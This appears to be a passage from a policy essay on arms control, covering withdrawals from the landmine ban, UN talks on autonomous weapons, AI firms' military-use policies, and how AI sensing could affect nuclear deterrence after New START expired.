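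Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International objects to Poland's decision for a different reason. He told reporters that the case for withdrawal supposedly rested on Ukraine's experience, yet nobody had produced data showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops. According to Portal Obronny, military experts credit a series of barriers with slowing the Russians. The effect of the mines would be hard to separate from that of the ditches, artillery and drones around them, and armies have reason to keep any such study secret. Still, a government that wants 15 million mines should have to show that they work, because it would lay them on or near its own land, where its citizens would live with those left behind. Almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may now contain mines or unexploded ordnance.

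Better sensors also help states that stay in the Ottawa Convention. In the American Spider system, for example, a tripwire alerts a soldier, who decides whether to set off the charge. This is legal under the convention because the person who touches the wire does not cause the explosion. Cameras and drones make such systems more practical by showing the operator who is there. These systems cost more than simple mines and depend on trained people and a working signal, so they are a poor substitute along hundreds of kilometres of forest. But they provide some of the same protection without requiring a state to leave the convention.

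New technology was therefore probably a secondary cause. Drones raised the value of minefields, including legal ones, and other governments saw this in the fighting in Ukraine. The greater change was that an invasion came to seem possible. In terms of the compliance condition, the ban had never brought these states any restraint from Russia. They kept it because they shared its humanitarian purpose and it put them at little disadvantage, but after 2022 they thought the disadvantage might be great.

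### Does lawful withdrawal do less damage?

The five governments could argue that they respected the law by leaving openly. The treaty they had joined gave them the right to withdraw, and they stayed bound by it until their notice expired. If they had remained in the treaty and laid mines after an attack, other states would have told them that their defences were illegal, as happened to Ukraine. The history of submarine warfare supports their argument. Governments restated a rule that many naval officers expected to break, and the Nuremberg judges later declined to punish anyone for breaking it.

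Opponents answer that a weapons ban is meant to hold during war, when the weapons are most likely to be used. If governments leave as soon as they seriously fear an attack, the ban restrains only governments with little reason to break it. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a charity that works with mine victims, says that Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty "further erodes" the wider norm against such weapons. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, gives a similar warning about humanitarian protections in general.

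The order of events gives this some support. Less than two weeks after Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions treaty took effect, the country and three neighbours announced that they wanted to leave the mine ban. Ukraine suspended its membership four months later. Lithuania's withdrawal may have made leaving seem more acceptable. But Russia had frightened all of these countries at the same time, and they might have acted the same way without that example.

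Every state that has left so far is next to or near Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). If the norm were collapsing generally, states far from Russia should be leaving too. In December 2025, 138 states voted for the resolution on cluster munitions, including 25 that have not joined the treaty. A more worrying case is Thailand's accusation that Cambodia, which like Thailand is a party to the mine ban, has laid new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denies the charge, and the *Monitor* has not confirmed it. If it is true, Cambodia broke the ban in secret while remaining a member, which would discredit the treaty more than a withdrawal with six months' notice.

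## Autonomous weapons and the talks on a ban

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapon systems, which choose and attack targets on their own. States have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Meanwhile, armies have seen in the war in Ukraine what capabilities they might give up by agreeing to such a treaty. In November 2026 about 100 states wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not. The CCW works by consensus, so its members extended the talks by two years.

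### Why armies want autonomy

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers it into the target by radio. Both armies jam the radio link, which also tends to fail just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then follows that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it. The drone can continue its attack if the link fails, but smoke, camouflage or a similar object nearby can still make it lose the target.

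Autonomy also lets one person direct more weapons. A pilot who flies a drone all the way to its target can manage only one at a time, and good pilots take months to train. If software does the flying, the same pilot could send ten. But if all ten reach their targets within the same two minutes, the pilot has an average of 12 seconds to consider each attack. Requiring more careful human judgement would remove part of the military advantage, much as the prize rules did for submarines.

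Speed is the oldest reason for making weapons autonomous. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that appears 25 kilometres from a warship arrives in about 36 seconds. Since around 1980, navies have had guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically while the crew supervises. Few governments want to ban these guns, because they defend ships against uncrewed objects. The same argument is now spreading to defence against drones, because a defender facing a large swarm may not have enough people to aim at each one.

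### How many drones it takes to hit something

The best-known estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study of Ukrainian drones for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so an attack that had needed eight or nine drones might need one or two.

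If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. Other estimates of the hit rate for drones flown by hand are higher than Bondar's, so by those estimates autonomy would improve it less.

| | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, CSIS | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Flown by hand, Royal United Services Institute, February 2025 | 20–40% | 2.5–5 |
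| Flown by hand, most units, a Ukrainian official in July 2024 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Autonomous terminal guidance, CSIS | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

The second row comes from Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, who found that 60–80% of Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets. The official was Max Makarchuk, who worked on AI for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme. He told Reuters that new pilots might hit their targets as little as 10% of the time, and predicted that AI could raise the rate to around 80%.

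Bondar's figures therefore resemble Makarchuk's rate for beginners and his forecast for AI. Her figures may be right, but she relied heavily on interviews, and Ukrainian officials and manufacturers had reasons to promote the technology. Nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without it. Crews may also save their better drones for easier or more valuable targets. Even when a drone hits an armoured vehicle, it often fails to destroy it.

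By the CSIS figures, autonomy makes each drone 3.5 to 8 times as effective, or 1.4 to 2.7 times as effective when compared with the units Makarchuk described. The size of the military benefit is uncertain, but autonomy is fairly certain to be well worth having even at the lower estimates. If a guidance computer adds a fifth to the price of a drone, it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, say from 50% to just over 60%.

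Armies can also defeat jamming without autonomy. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin glass fibre carrying the video and the pilot's commands. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, and each drone still needs its own pilot. Even so, having this alternative could help a ban on autonomous weapons succeed, because one of the factors Crootof lists is whether a weapon is the only means to some end.

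These figures also measure something that a treaty would probably allow. Most drones with terminal guidance are not autonomous weapon systems in the full sense, because a person chooses the target before the software takes over. There is much less evidence about how useful it is to let the drone choose the target. According to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but no army has yet used them widely.

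However, a drone that can follow a tank needs only tank-recognition software to start looking for one. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets using a commercial Nvidia computer.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned them before armies had used them widely. It forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in people who are not looking through magnifying equipment. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as a precedent.

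Armies lost very little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. They kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling enemy sensors, and the protocol does not prohibit blindness that such uses cause incidentally. They could also still use other weapons against enemy soldiers. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser that would find and disable enemy optics and could also have damaged eyes, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1995. The ban did cover a real weapon, since a Chinese company was offering a laser that could blind people, but no army's plans depended on one, and any army that used it risked having its own soldiers blinded.

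The horror of being blinded was also unusually easy to imagine, and the Red Cross had spent years documenting what sudden blindness would do to young soldiers. Autonomous weapons are harder to condemn this way, because the wound is the same whether a person or a program chose the victim. The objections to them concern the decision to kill, the possibility of mistakes and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. They are serious, but they give an army less reason to think it would be better off without the weapon.

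### What the experts agreed

In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the official text reproduced by the United Nations (2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The group met for ten days a year for three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

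The experts finally agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described it as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood the final wording. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he said the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers intended.

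The definition avoids the weakness of the 1899 gas declaration, which covered only shells whose "sole object" was to spread gas. A government could not escape it by calling an armed drone a reconnaissance aircraft. The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets chosen by soldiers, such as one enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the weapon selects. The definition would therefore seem to cover a drone sent to find any tank in a valley, but not one that a pilot locks on to a specific tank.

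The group agreed on much less about what states may not do. The report affirms that the laws of war apply, that armed forces need "control and human judgment" to comply with them, and that people remain responsible. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a meeting the following week at which several countries listed what the experts had deleted. Brazil regretted the loss of requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that their actions be traceable, and said the language on prohibitions had become weaker. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland the loss of new legal reviews after a weapon is modified. Austria blamed a few delegations, without naming them, for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute.

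The deleted passages were the ones that would have constrained a weapon whose software changes often. Türkiye accepted the remaining text only with conditions. It said that "must" in the report referred only to duties a state already had, that control did not have to be constant or direct, and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty.

### Who wanted what

At that September meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new limits and that autonomous weapons had big advantages, including less harm to civilians. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form that control took. It also wanted the experts' group to remain a place for discussion.

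The United States was more positive about the group's work. It asked for more meetings over several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, and proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they applied the law. Its delegate did not rule out an instrument, but the proposal would not have required the United States to give anything up. Israel said little except that it wanted further discussion that did not prejudge the outcome. India also favoured more talks and warned against stigmatising new technology.

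China's position was vague. It supported developing rules within the CCW and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2018 it had said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that few armies would want one. The definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they were running. China could therefore support a ban in principle without giving up anything it was likely to build.

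Support for negotiations was growing quickly among other states. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, counted more than 40 states in favour at the start of the experts' March session and more than 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined. In September Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the CCW's African members, and Ireland said the two groups together made up a majority. The Red Cross delegate said repeatedly that the experts' mandate was finished, and argued that the only sensible next step was to write the treaty.

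The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had been moving in the same direction. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) is the source for the first two votes below.

| Vote | In favour | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | Requested a report by the secretary-general |
| December 2024 | 166 | Arranged informal consultations in New York |
| December 2025 | 164 | Called on CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
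| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | Called for negotiating an instrument |

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records six votes against and seven abstentions in December 2025. The 2026 figure comes from the Assembly's disarmament committee. Support stayed at around 165 states while the resolutions became more demanding, which suggests more progress than the totals alone show. But the resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without deciding whether it would give up a weapon.

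The United States and Russia have also opposed steps far short of a treaty. In December 2025 both voted against a resolution on military AI whose main practical step was to arrange informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5.

### The November 2026 conference

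The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'*, around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

Russia began by objecting to the agenda and to the presence of observers, including the European Union, as HotNews.ro's *ONU va stabili reguli privind folosirea în luptă a „roboților ucigași”* reports. The dispute forced organizers to cancel some formal meetings, and the conference never held the review of existing rules that it was meant to hold. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four on Saturday morning. Some rejected the word "negotiate", so the final mandate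 uses "elaborate" instead.

Under that mandate, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. According to the Turkish news site Anews, they are then expected to recommend what legal form it should take. The instrument could still become a binding protocol to the CCW, but any one of the 128 members can block that in 2028, as any one could in 2026.

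The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is for an instrument, not only elements of one as before. But a text about applying existing law might contain no new prohibitions. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," and by 2028 armies will have had two more years to build the weapons into their plans.

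It is harder to say how much the weapons' value in Ukraine contributed to this outcome. The United States and Russia were already resisting a treaty before the full-scale invasion of 2022, when there was little combat evidence that autonomy was useful. Russia has also obstructed talks on subjects in which it has no comparable military interest, and its relations with most European states are very poor. Military value does help explain who objected, since the main opponents are leading developers of these weapons. But France, also a large arms producer, told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

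The war probably hardened these positions more than it created them. A government that had doubted whether autonomous weapons would work now had to consider that its enemy might have them. The war also increased support for rules, because Ireland and others could point to real weapons on a battlefield.

### A ban nobody could easily check

A drone that needs a person's approval before it attacks can look exactly like one that does not. Both have a camera, a computer, a radio and an explosive charge. The difference may be a software setting, which soldiers can change in minutes and change back before an inspection. This puts autonomous weapons in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where states have agreed on almost nothing.

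Few governments would let inspectors read a weapon's software, because an enemy who learned how the weapon recognises its targets could work out how to fool it. Even if inspectors were allowed to read the software, the weapon might use a different version in battle. A country could also break out of a ban extremely quickly. Germany needed years to build enough submarines to threaten Britain, while an army with 100,000 remotely piloted drones that already carried suitable computers could make them autonomous with a software update.

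In the simple game of compliance, a state gets a payoff of 3 from complying. If the chance of catching and punishing a cheat falls from 30% to 5%, the highest payoff from cheating that the agreement can survive drops from 8.4 to 3.9, so even a modest advantage from cheating would be enough to break the rule. States make much the same calculation before they sign, and a state that expects its rival to cheat undetected has good reason to stay out.

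It is also hard to establish after an attack whether a weapon chose its own target. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating forces in Libya the year before, and described them as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had chosen its own target there or killed anyone. The manufacturer said the drone needed an operator. Wreckage can reveal a powerful computer, as it did with the V2U, but a drone may use such a computer only to navigate.

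The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Every attack would leave a sealed electronic record of who authorised it and what that person had seen. The state would give an international body only a short code calculated from the record. The code would reveal nothing, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Investigators who suspected a violation could ask to see that one record. This would protect most military secrets and let honest states prove their innocence. It would not reveal an attack that a state never recorded, and a state losing a war might stop cooperating.

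Some proposed rules depend less on the software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. If a drone struck a group of people on an open road, investigators would know that no autonomous weapon should have attacked them, but they would still have to find out whether a pilot was involved. Even so, a rule this simple has the clarity that helped the ban on gas, and it would let navies keep their missile defences.

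### New law or existing law?

The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Russia argues that these rules are enough, and India adds that limits on the technology could hold back legitimate research. Russia's argument has some merit, because an army that sends out a weapon it cannot aim properly is breaking the law whatever technology the weapon uses. An accurate machine might also kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier or an unguided shell.

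Supporters of a treaty answer that general rules do not settle how much a commander must know about where and when a weapon will strike, or who is responsible when it attacks the wrong target. Austria warned that countries could interpret such rules in many different ways. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that governments should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals.

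The supporters have the better argument on the law, since governments adopted specific treaties on mines and blinding lasers even though the general rules already applied to them. The opponents' argument also assumes that each state will judge its own weapons honestly. But a treaty would still be hard to verify. Its main effect might be to make armies train and equip themselves on the assumption that a person decides whether to attack, as the condemnation of gas kept armies from preparing to use it. That effect takes years to develop, and it works best before armies have come to rely on the weapon.

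### Leaving the CCW behind

A group of willing states could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did in the Oslo process on cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations over the objections of the United States and Russia. Before the November conference, Panama also mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of members to call a special conference on a new protocol. A special conference would start talks, but the objecting states could also take part.

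Several states that want rules still prefer to hold the talks in the CCW. South Africa, which supports a treaty, warned in September that moving them would deepen divisions. Singapore said that a binding agreement could hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons did not join.

The mine ban changed what many armies did even though the main powers did not join, but five members left once they feared a Russian invasion. If the main powers also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would put the same five states at the same disadvantage, and those weapons may matter more in a future war than mines do. Such a treaty would probably last longest among states that do not expect to fight Russia or China.

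An outside treaty might still be worth having. Companies that sell to many countries might avoid building weapons that half their customers could not buy, and the United States might follow some of the rules without signing, as it did for years with land mines. But these effects would take time, and campaigners would have to accept a first version that did not bind the armies they worry about most.

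### The same pressure on AI companies

American policy allows autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. It reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems.

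As governments bought more AI, the companies that make it relaxed their own limits on military use. In 2018 Google promised not to design AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. OpenAI had removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it still forbade using its products to develop weapons. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defending against drones.

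Fear of China was only part of the reason. Defence contracts are valuable, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made military work more acceptable to many engineers. A company can also drop its own limit more easily than a state can leave a treaty, because it needs no notice period or vote. And a company that refuses a contract must expect a competitor to take it, a problem that also weakens promises to pause AI development.

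Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its models ran on classified networks. It objected to their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the phrase. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he considered current AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

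The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should decide how armed forces use their equipment, and that no supplier should have a veto in the middle of an operation. The principle is reasonable, but a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. On 27 February President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

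Anthropic sued in two courts. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while the litigation continued.

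Refusals like Anthropic's have little effect on the drones in Ukraine, which use small image-recognition programs that many firms can write. Large language models are more useful for analysing intelligence, suggesting targets or coordinating many weapons. A refusal might slow that work, but only if other suppliers refused too.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said its models would run only in data centres, not on weapons, and would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can change when the second limit applies.

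## AI that finds missiles and submarines: nuclear limits after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and by late November the two countries had announced no talks on a replacement. A government will accept a limit on its nuclear forces only if it expects enough of them to survive a surprise attack. AI could weaken that confidence by helping an attacker find hidden missiles and submarines. This could make the next treaty harder to agree on, although AI had little to do with the end of New START.

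### How many weapons survive

A country's second-strike force is the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack and could be used to retaliate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the superpowers came to rely on these forces as the early American lead disappeared. The safest way to protect a missile is to hide it. Russia, China and North Korea put some of their missiles on trucks, and the larger nuclear powers keep many at sea in submarines.

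Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability q. On average, 100 × (1 − q) survive. If the country thinks it needs 20 survivors to deter an attack, it must have 20/(1 − q) launchers to begin with.

| Chance of losing each launcher (q) | Average survivors out of 100 | Launchers needed for 20 survivors | Chance that none of the 100 survives |
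|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | Almost zero |
| 0.8 | 20 | 100 | Almost zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2,000 | 37% |

A treaty that caps each side at 100 launchers leaves the country with 30 more survivors than it needs when q is 0.5, and just enough when q is 0.8. At 0.9 the country needs 200 launchers but the treaty allows only 100, even though its rival may have built nothing that the treaty prohibits. Restraint has become less useful to the country, which means a lower R in the compliance condition.

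The last column assumes that losses are independent, so that finding one launcher does not help the attacker find another. Real losses may be linked, since a stolen patrol schedule could expose every launcher at once, and a decoy that fools the attacker's software could save them all. If the attacker's method has a 90% chance of working against every launcher and a 10% chance of working against none, the average is still 10 survivors, but the chance that none survive is 90%. AI might strengthen this link, because the same program would be looking for all the launchers and could make the same mistake about each.

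### Trucks, submarines and missile defence

Radar satellites can photograph a missile truck at night and through cloud, but someone has to find it among thousands of images. Software can search them much faster than people can, which matters because the truck moves. Suppose it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a warhead destroys any truck within 4 kilometres. If analysts take an hour to find the truck in the images, it could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where it was photographed when the missile lands. Covering that area would take about 225 warheads. If software finds the truck in one minute, about 27 would be enough. Nearly all the remaining delay is the missile's flight time, which AI cannot shorten. An attacker might need fewer warheads in practice, because the trucks mostly keep to roads and spend a lot of time parked.

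The record of hunting mobile missiles is poor. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's Scud launchers, and a study for the US Air Force could not confirm that these missions destroyed a single launcher. Some of the targets they hit were decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors are far better now, but decoys have also improved.

Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Navies therefore mostly listen for them, but a modern submarine can be about as quiet as the sea around it. AI could combine readings too faint to be convincing alone, from underwater microphones, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for disturbances on the surface. However, it cannot recover a signal that never reached a sensor. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor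 twice as far away receives about an eighth of it.

The ocean's size is the other obstacle. If a submarine patrols an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Europe, and each sensor can detect it from 5 kilometres away, covering the area would take about 127,000 sensors. If better software doubled the range, it would still take about 32,000, and each would need power and a way to transmit its data.

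An attacker might not need to search the whole ocean, because submarines leave from known ports and often pass through narrow straits. During the Cold War the United States used microphones on the seabed to track Soviet submarines heading into the Atlantic. The Soviet Union responded by building quieter submarines and longer-range missiles that the submarines could fire from waters near home. Countries also have far fewer submarines than missile trucks. If a country keeps eight submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each, the chance of losing all eight is 43%, which is far higher than the chance of losing all of 100 trucks at the same odds.

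Missile defence makes these losses more serious. AI could help distinguish real warheads from decoys and assign targets to interceptors. If the interceptors stopped half of the missiles that survived a first strike, a country facing a q of 0.9 would need 400 launchers to get 20 missiles through.

### Could a disarming strike work?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. They estimated that one warhead from an American submarine had less than a one in ten chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a four in five chance by 2017. They warned that deep cuts in nuclear arsenals could be risky because an attacker would have fewer targets.

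Their best numbers are for silos, which cannot move and which satellites found long ago. For mobile launchers, they studied North Korea, a small country with few good roads. Russia has about 140 times as much land, so the result does not easily apply there. Their argument is strongest for small arsenals, such as North Korea's today or China's until recently.

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues the opposite in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Even a very advanced AI could not reliably estimate the attack's chances of success, because it would have no comparable event to learn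 from. Fearon expects few leaders would risk their cities on such an estimate.

He also draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining sensor data well enough for such a strike may be beyond any computer, especially if the defender keeps adding decoys. This argument is less convincing than the point about testing, since a problem with no practical exact solution can still have a good approximate one. But decoys do help the defender. Suppose an attacker can strike 120 targets and faces 100 launchers and 300 decoys that it cannot tell apart. On average it destroys 30 launchers, whereas without the decoys it could have aimed at all 100.

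The defender can use AI too, to design better decoys or plan routes that avoid passing satellites. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon's chapter suggests moving missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy vessel could hunt them. But such measures can make treaties harder to verify, because hiding launchers from an attacker also hides them from the other party's satellites.

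Fearon is probably right that AI will not make a disarming strike reliable against Russia or the United States. But even an unreliable strike could tempt a leader who expects to be attacked within hours, because they may prefer retaliation by 10 missiles to a first strike by 100. Fearon accepts that such mutual fear could make a crisis more dangerous. He also expects that even modest improvements in one side's ability to find the other's weapons would lead the other side to build more of them or develop new ways to deliver them.

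### Why fear may be enough

In 2017, Geist and his RAND colleague Andrew Lohn held workshops with experts on AI and nuclear weapons. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), they concluded that AI's effect on nuclear strategy would depend at least as much on what rivals believed it could do as on what it could really do. Karl Mueller similarly argues in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that fear that a rival is close to a disarming capability could provoke an attack, even if the capability is a fantasy.

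Such fears are hard to disprove, because a navy would hide an ability to track enemy submarines and would gain nothing by admitting that it lacked one. Governments also have to decide early, because new missiles and submarines take a decade or more to build. Suppose planners see an 80% chance that q will stay at 0.5 and a 20% chance that it will rise to 0.9. They can expect an average of 42 survivors out of 100, twice what they need. But a cautious government will plan for the bad case, with 10 survivors, and may therefore refuse a 20-year cap. The Americans who feared Soviet missiles in the 1970s made a similar choice based on accuracy figures that turned out to be wrong.

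*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) considers AI more likely to cause a global catastrophe through its effects on nuclear weapons than through autonomous weapons. It also notes that armed forces are slow to adopt new technology and that early versions often fail outside the conditions they were designed for. This is a reason to doubt that AI will soon be able to find missiles and submarines, though that may not reassure a rival.

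### How New START ended

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Both countries said they would still keep to the limits.

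Putin later offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump made no formal response. He called New START a "bad deal" and said it was being "grossly violated", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The arms control official Thomas DiNanno said an extension would not have benefited the United States, because the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or any of China's.

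AI hardly featured in either government's public reasons. When the treaty expired, the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) named AI as one of several technologies that could make crises more likely, according to Geo News' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. But the war in Ukraine had already ended most verification, and the dispute over China would have existed without AI.

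In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discussed a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. The US and Russian militaries also agreed to resume high-level contacts, which they had suspended in 2021. By August little had come of this. An unnamed source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives.

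Each country could add warheads fairly quickly, because many of its missiles carry fewer than they were designed for. Experts quoted by Geo News said each could deploy hundreds more within a couple of years. Russia's ambassador in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use this spare capacity, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In July Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher in Moscow, told the Russian radio service NSN that Washington would probably expand its arsenal but had not yet decided to. In October Balzer argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the administration would be right to add warheads.

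New missiles take much longer to deploy. The American Sentinel, which is due to replace the Minuteman III, should enter service in the early 2030s, and its cost has risen from $78 billion to more than $141 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*. The Air Force may buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Since Sentinel replaces an existing missile, new silos do not necessarily mean a larger force.

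### The argument about China

The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, up from a little over 200 in 2020, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026). American forecasts put the total at about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have around 4,000, with roughly 1,700 deployed on long-range forces. The deployed figure is above New START's limit of 1,550 mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

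In October 2026 Trump predicted that China would catch up within five years. To go from 600 warheads to 4,000 in that time, China would have to add 680 a year, nearly seven times as many as it added each year between 2020 and 2024. Matching only the number of deployed American warheads would take about 220 a year, still more than twice the earlier rate.

American officials have a better argument for a higher cap than the total number of warheads. The United States plans to be able to attack an enemy's nuclear weapons, and China has recently built about 300 new silos. At two warheads per silo, those alone would require 600 American warheads, more than a third of what New START allowed. An American planner could therefore want a higher cap even if Russia stayed within its own. But this argument depends on the aim of destroying China's silos. If the United States wanted only to be able to retaliate,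 it would need enough of its own weapons to survive an attack, and many of those on submarines would survive whether China had 600 warheads or 1,000.

China refuses three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller, and says they should reduce theirs first. It is expanding its arsenal partly because a small force had to contend with American satellites, accurate missiles and missile defences all at once. If an attack left China with 10 missiles, the United States could fire four interceptors at each, since it has 44. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of success, one missile in 16 would get through, so China could expect fewer than one to arrive. Decoys would improve its chances, but a government would not want to rely on them entirely.

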